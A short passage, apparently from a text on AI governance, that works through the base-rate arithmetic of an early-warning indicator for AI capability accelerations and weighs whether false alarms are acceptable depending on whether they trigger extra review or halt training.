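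Anyone who wants to act sooner has to accept false alarms. Suppose an indicator detects nine out of ten real accelerations, but also goes off in two out of ten periods without one. If a real acceleration begins in one period out of ten, two-thirds of the alarms will be false. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to extra testing or an outside review, which do little harm compared with missing a real acceleration. It is much harder to accept if each alarm halts the training of new models.
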